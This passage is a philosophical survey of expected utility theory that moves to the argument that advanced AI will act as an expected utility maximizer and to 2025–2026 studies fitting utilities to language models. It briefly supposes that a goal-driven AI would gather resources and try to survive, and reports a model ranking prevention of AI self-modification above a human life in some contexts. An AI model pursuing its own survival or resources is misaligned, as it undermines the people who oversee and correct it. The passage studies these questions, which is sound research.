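Two defences of the orthodox rule come from Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*. One treats the value that an agent assigns to an option as an estimate of the utility the option will actually bring. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates the argument with bets on a fair coin:

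| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Actual utility if heads | Actual utility if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If we measure each set of estimates by the sum of its squared errors, the expected utilities have a total error of 50² + 50² = 5,000 however the coin lands, while the risk-weighted values have a total error of 75² + 25² = 6,250. Pettigrew proves that for every rival rule, some set of expected utilities is closer to the truth than the rule's estimates, whatever happens.

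A realist needs this kind of argument because it doesn't rely on the axioms. Buchak points out that it concerns the estimates as a group. It doesn't show that the risk-weighting agent will choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. If we add up the errors in the example without squaring them, both sets of estimates are off by 100. The larger doubt is whether an agent should rank options by the best estimate of their utility. Someone who worries about the worst case can agree that 50 is the best estimate for the £100 ticket and still think the estimate isn't all that matters.

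Pettigrew also defends orthodox theory by arguing that it can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory allows if the description of each outcome includes the gamble that produced it. For the risk-weighting agent, "£100 won on the ticket" then has a utility of 50 instead of 100, so the ticket's expected utility is 25, as Buchak's rule requires.

Buchak objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognizable in the agent. In the £40 case, Pettigrew's method multiplies the original utility of winning by 0.5 and that of losing by 1.5. If we first add 100 to all the original utilities, which should make no difference, winning £100 on the ticket gets 0.5 × 200 = 100 and winning nothing gets 1.5 × 100 = 150. Losing now has a higher utility than winning, though the preferences between gambles haven't changed. This may not bother a formalist, but it should bother a realist who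 wants the numbers to measure desire, unless desire has a natural zero point that determines which scale to use.

### Different readings for different purposes

Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable for describing how people choose, but that normative decision theory cannot dispense with the behaviouristic one. Thoma disagrees about description, for the reasons given above. The problems with the representation theorem give some support to Okasha's view of normative theory. If the axioms are the only reason to maximize expected utility, they support maximizing the expectation only of the function that the theorem constructs. A realist can resist this by finding a separate argument for averaging the utilities people really have. Pettigrew's argument about estimates would provide one if it worked, and so would the direct defence that Meacham and Weisberg recommend.

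Functionalists hope to avoid choosing between the constructivist and realist readings. They define utility partly by its role in producing preferences, so they can deny that Holmes has Moriarty's utilities, which produce none of Holmes's preferences. Whether this helps with the norm of maximizing expected utility depends on what else utility's role includes.

Suppose utility's role includes only producing preferences by the expectation rule. Then an agent whose choices all maximize the expected square root of money has square-root utility, and saying that it really wants money linearly makes no more sense than it did for a formalist. An occasional choice that doesn't fit can still count as a lapse. But the violations that psychologists have found are systematic, so it is doubtful that people have any state with this role. Moscati raises a related worry about Dietrich and List, whose position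 he calls functionalism because they count as real whatever our best theories posit. He thinks this makes preferences real by fiat and assumes that there is one best theory. On another approach, which Herbert Simon began and Gerd Gigerenzer developed, people choose by simple rules of thumb, without preferences.

A functionalist can give utility a broader role than summarizing preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, following David Christensen, note that beliefs and desires are connected with much besides preference, including anger and fear. How strongly someone wants money might also show in how hard they will work for it, or how disappointed they are to lose it. A functionalist could then say that two agents with identical preferences have different utilities.

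*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* helps show when this is plausible. The draft defends structural realism, on which Zynda's strange numbers and the ordinary probabilities describe the same beliefs in different notation. But some differences are more than notation. Suppose two people are betting on whether it will rain or be sunny. One thinks the two are equally likely and values money the same in either. The other thinks rain has a probability of only one third, but values money twice as much when it rains. They will accept the same bets, because the second person's lower probability for rain is offset by the greater value they place on money when it rains. A constructivist has to treat these as two descriptions of one state of mind, while a structural realist can say that the two people believe and want different things.

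The draft is mainly about beliefs, but we can ask the same question about the two rows of the £40 table. If only the agent's choices between gambles bear on how much it wants money, the rows look like two notations for one psychology. They describe different agents only if something besides those choices makes it true that one agent wants the hundredth pound as much as the first. A functionalist who includes effort and disappointment in the role of utility can point to such facts and then say that an agent with linear desires isn't maximizing expected utility when it takes the £40. But those facts don't favour the expectation rule over Buchak's. The functionalist still has to explain why an agent that wants money linearly should value the ticket at 50 and not at 25.

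## What each reading does to the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Some AI researchers have used the axioms to predict what advanced AI will do. Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it from 2015. It starts with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent then has what it started with, less three pence. An agent with circular preferences will accept such trades for as long as anyone offers them, and a highly capable agent presumably won't.

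Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version of the argument, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. It has three premises:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, some series of trades would bring a guaranteed loss to an agent that violates it.
- Avoidance: AI that is roughly as capable as humans will not be open to such losses.
- Informativeness: knowing that AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

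Exploitability and Avoidance imply that AI will satisfy the axioms. By the representation theorem, it will then behave as if it maximized expected utility.

The conclusion that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility requires only constructivism, and even a formalist can accept it. It differs from two other claims. The first is that AI *ought* to maximize expected utility. We can use this to predict what AI will do only if AI does what it ought to do. The second is the realist claim that AI will contain utilities and maximize their expectation. This needs an extra premise, because an agent that we can represent as a maximizer may not be one.

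### Whether capable agents will obey the axioms

Bales thinks all three premises are false. Exploitability fails because nobody has found a suitable argument for Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather keep B than accept any risk of C, however small. It may pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of C, or even a 0.001% risk. This is odd, but the penny removes some risk, so the agent's loss is not guaranteed. One could drop Continuity and settle for a weaker theory, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

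Elliott Thornley goes further and denies that there are any "coherence theorems", meaning theorems proving that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to make choices that leave it worse off with no benefit in return. The representation theorems aren't about losses, and an agent that violates Completeness (it can't rank some of its options) can avoid such losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Bales replies that Thornley is asking whether AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility, and suspects that the argument for Completeness succeeds if we only want to model the AI's behaviour.

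Avoidance looks plausible because developers will work hard to make AI competent and abandon systems that aren't. But companies also face strong pressure to decide well, and many boards still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards survive this, presumably because nobody can exploit the cycle or because voting has other benefits.

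An AI may also have little to gain from perfect consistency. A flaw in its preferences does no harm unless someone discovers it and can offer the right trades, and a swindler who can't exploit the flaw can still cheat the AI by lying. Removing every inconsistency would take computing power and training effort that could improve the AI in other ways. Bales therefore defends the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation pushes AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer, mostly in situations it is likely to meet, but may not push it very far.

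### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Bales argues that even if AI did satisfy the axioms, this would tell us nothing about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The agent that bought back its own apple may value a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. If each difference is worth more than a penny to the agent, every trade was a good one. The same kind of redescription made Maurice's preferences about holidays consistent.

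Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a general recipe in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be a possible next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any agent's behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and less to anything else. This is true even of a robot that only twitches.

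A formalist has no grounds for rejecting this function, since it represents the robot's behaviour perfectly. The as-if conclusion is therefore true, but it would be true of any agent, so the argument doesn't need its premises about exploitation. Those premises also become hard to apply. If the agent with the apple really has preferences about which fruit it holds at which time, then it paid three pence for a sequence it wanted, and nobody has exploited it.

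### What the replies assume about the AI's goals

Shah concedes that the representation theorem isn't empty. The recipe covers what the agent would do after every possible history, including histories that never happen, but it leaves out choices between lotteries over whole histories. If we also knew how the agent would make those choices, we might find that it violates Independence. But it could never face most of them, just as Maurice could never choose between his two ways of staying at home. This reply allows the AI to have any goals, but it assumes that the AI has preferences about such lotteries, and a twitching robot doesn't seem to have any.

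Another reply is to let utility depend only on the resulting state of the world, such as how much fruit and money the agent has at the end. The three trades are then simply a loss. This assumes that the AI cares about results and not about how it gets them. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons to expect this, such as people wanting AI that pursues goals, but those reasons concern how people build AI and don't come from the axioms. The assumption also doesn't hold for everyone. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home may simply have wanted a trip.

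Bales agrees that the argument needs some limit on the AI's utility function, and suggests looking for one in current training methods or in a general tendency towards simple goals. An AI that gets one unit of utility for each game of chess won, wherever and whenever it is played, would plausibly try to gather resources and survive. That prediction is important, but most of it comes from knowing the AI's goal.

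Grace replies that Shah has shown only what is possible, while people who worry about AI need to know what is likely. One of her examples is a program that arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that seems worse than the one it had for $5. We could invent a utility function on which this sequence is ideal. But if the program really prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives the program and its makers a reason to change it.

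Grace expects such changes to produce a more consistent version of the same ordinary preferences. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. An agent that wastes less also gets more of what it wants, so it will tend to look more goal-directed.

This reply assumes that the AI has preferences inside it, and that they concern ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, so a formalist can't use it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree where to go. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to respond to it, and many still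 have the Allais preferences.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Whether an AI has preferences of this kind is partly an empirical question. A realist would want a utility function to fit the AI's choices well and also to predict what it does in other settings. A realist would also want evidence that something inside the AI corresponds to the utilities and helps produce the choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers. On their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

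P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as the language models got larger. In the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1%.

This method infers the differences between utilities from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred them from choices between lotteries, so lotteries provide a further test. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. A model that followed Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would rate this lottery well below the average. The two figures were closer in larger models, including when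 the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates.

These results support the claim that expected utility theory represents the choices of larger models. They are more informative than Shah's recipe because the outcomes were fixed in advance and the formula could have failed, but a formalist can accept all of the results.

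### Whether the preferences are stable

Later work has found limits to this representation, but one was visible from the start, since even strong models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues think that models do this to express indifference when the question gives them no way to state it. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports severe order bias in some of 30 models tested on choices between short-term and long-term options. The paper treats a choice that changes with the order of the options as expressing no preference.

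A model's preferences can also depend on the task it is doing. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities stayed much the same when the language, phrasing or labels changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no added context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

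The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another varied more across contexts. These rates depend on which outcome has zero utility, so Trhlik and colleagues assigned zero to "no change" in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was still 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

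This counts against the idea that a model has one precise utility function that stays the same across tasks. It doesn't show that the model has no preferences, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate changes in what a model prefers from changes in what it infers users expect. A constructivist could also count the same event as two different outcomes when it appears in a school essay and in a news article, but that would bring back the triviality problem.

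Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps. They then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements. If a model prefers each step to the one below, it should choose higher steps over any outside statement at least as often as it chooses lower ones. The models chose the higher step about 97% of the time when the steps were compared directly. Against the outside statements, though, the rate at which they chose each step never fell from bottom to top in only 59.5% of the sequences.

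Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Turning reasoning on raised the score for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 that Ajayi and colleagues tested. The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and most sequences rose overall. But a flat sequence passes, so a model that doesn't respond to the differences between steps can still score well. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its average sequence was notably flat.

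Some inconsistencies may arise the way the company board's do. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models whom a runaway car should sacrifice, among other questions. gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Several consistent rankings can explain a cycle that persists over many answers, if the model sometimes follows one and sometimes another, but independent random variation around a single ranking can't. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings, which often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

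The rankings in the mixture need not be competing sets of values. When OLMo 3 7B was asked which of two American cities has more people, the best fit to its answers used the equivalent of nearly five rankings, although only one ranking is correct. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing the models' behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism behind it.

### Evidence of something real inside the model

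Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, to find out whether the utilities affect anything beyond "A" or "B" answers. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to open questions, but the models were still only stating a preference.

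A functionalist who gives utility a broader role would expect it to affect effort too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know about the prizes preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

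The models could have done better work, because telling them that it was important to perform well improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations. Some prizes did affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work lost to work written with no sponsor about 60% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman чose these causes because training had probably taught models to oppose them, without using the fitted utilities. Their main result is evidence against utilities that motivate models as desires motivate people, at least in writing tasks. Other behaviour may be different, since they cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and their refusals.

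The most direct evidence for realism comes from activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Mazeika and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it processed the description of a single outcome, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to estimate the outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that larger models encode much of the information needed to rank an outcome before they process the alternative. Neither Shah's recipe nor formalism gives a reason to expect this.

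Even so, the probes may have found something other than utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained the probes on the models' choices, so the probes could have picked up any feature that chosen outcomes tend to share, such as sounding pleasant. A stronger test would be to alter the activations a probe uses and check whether the model's choices, including its choices between lotteries, change in line with the new utilities.
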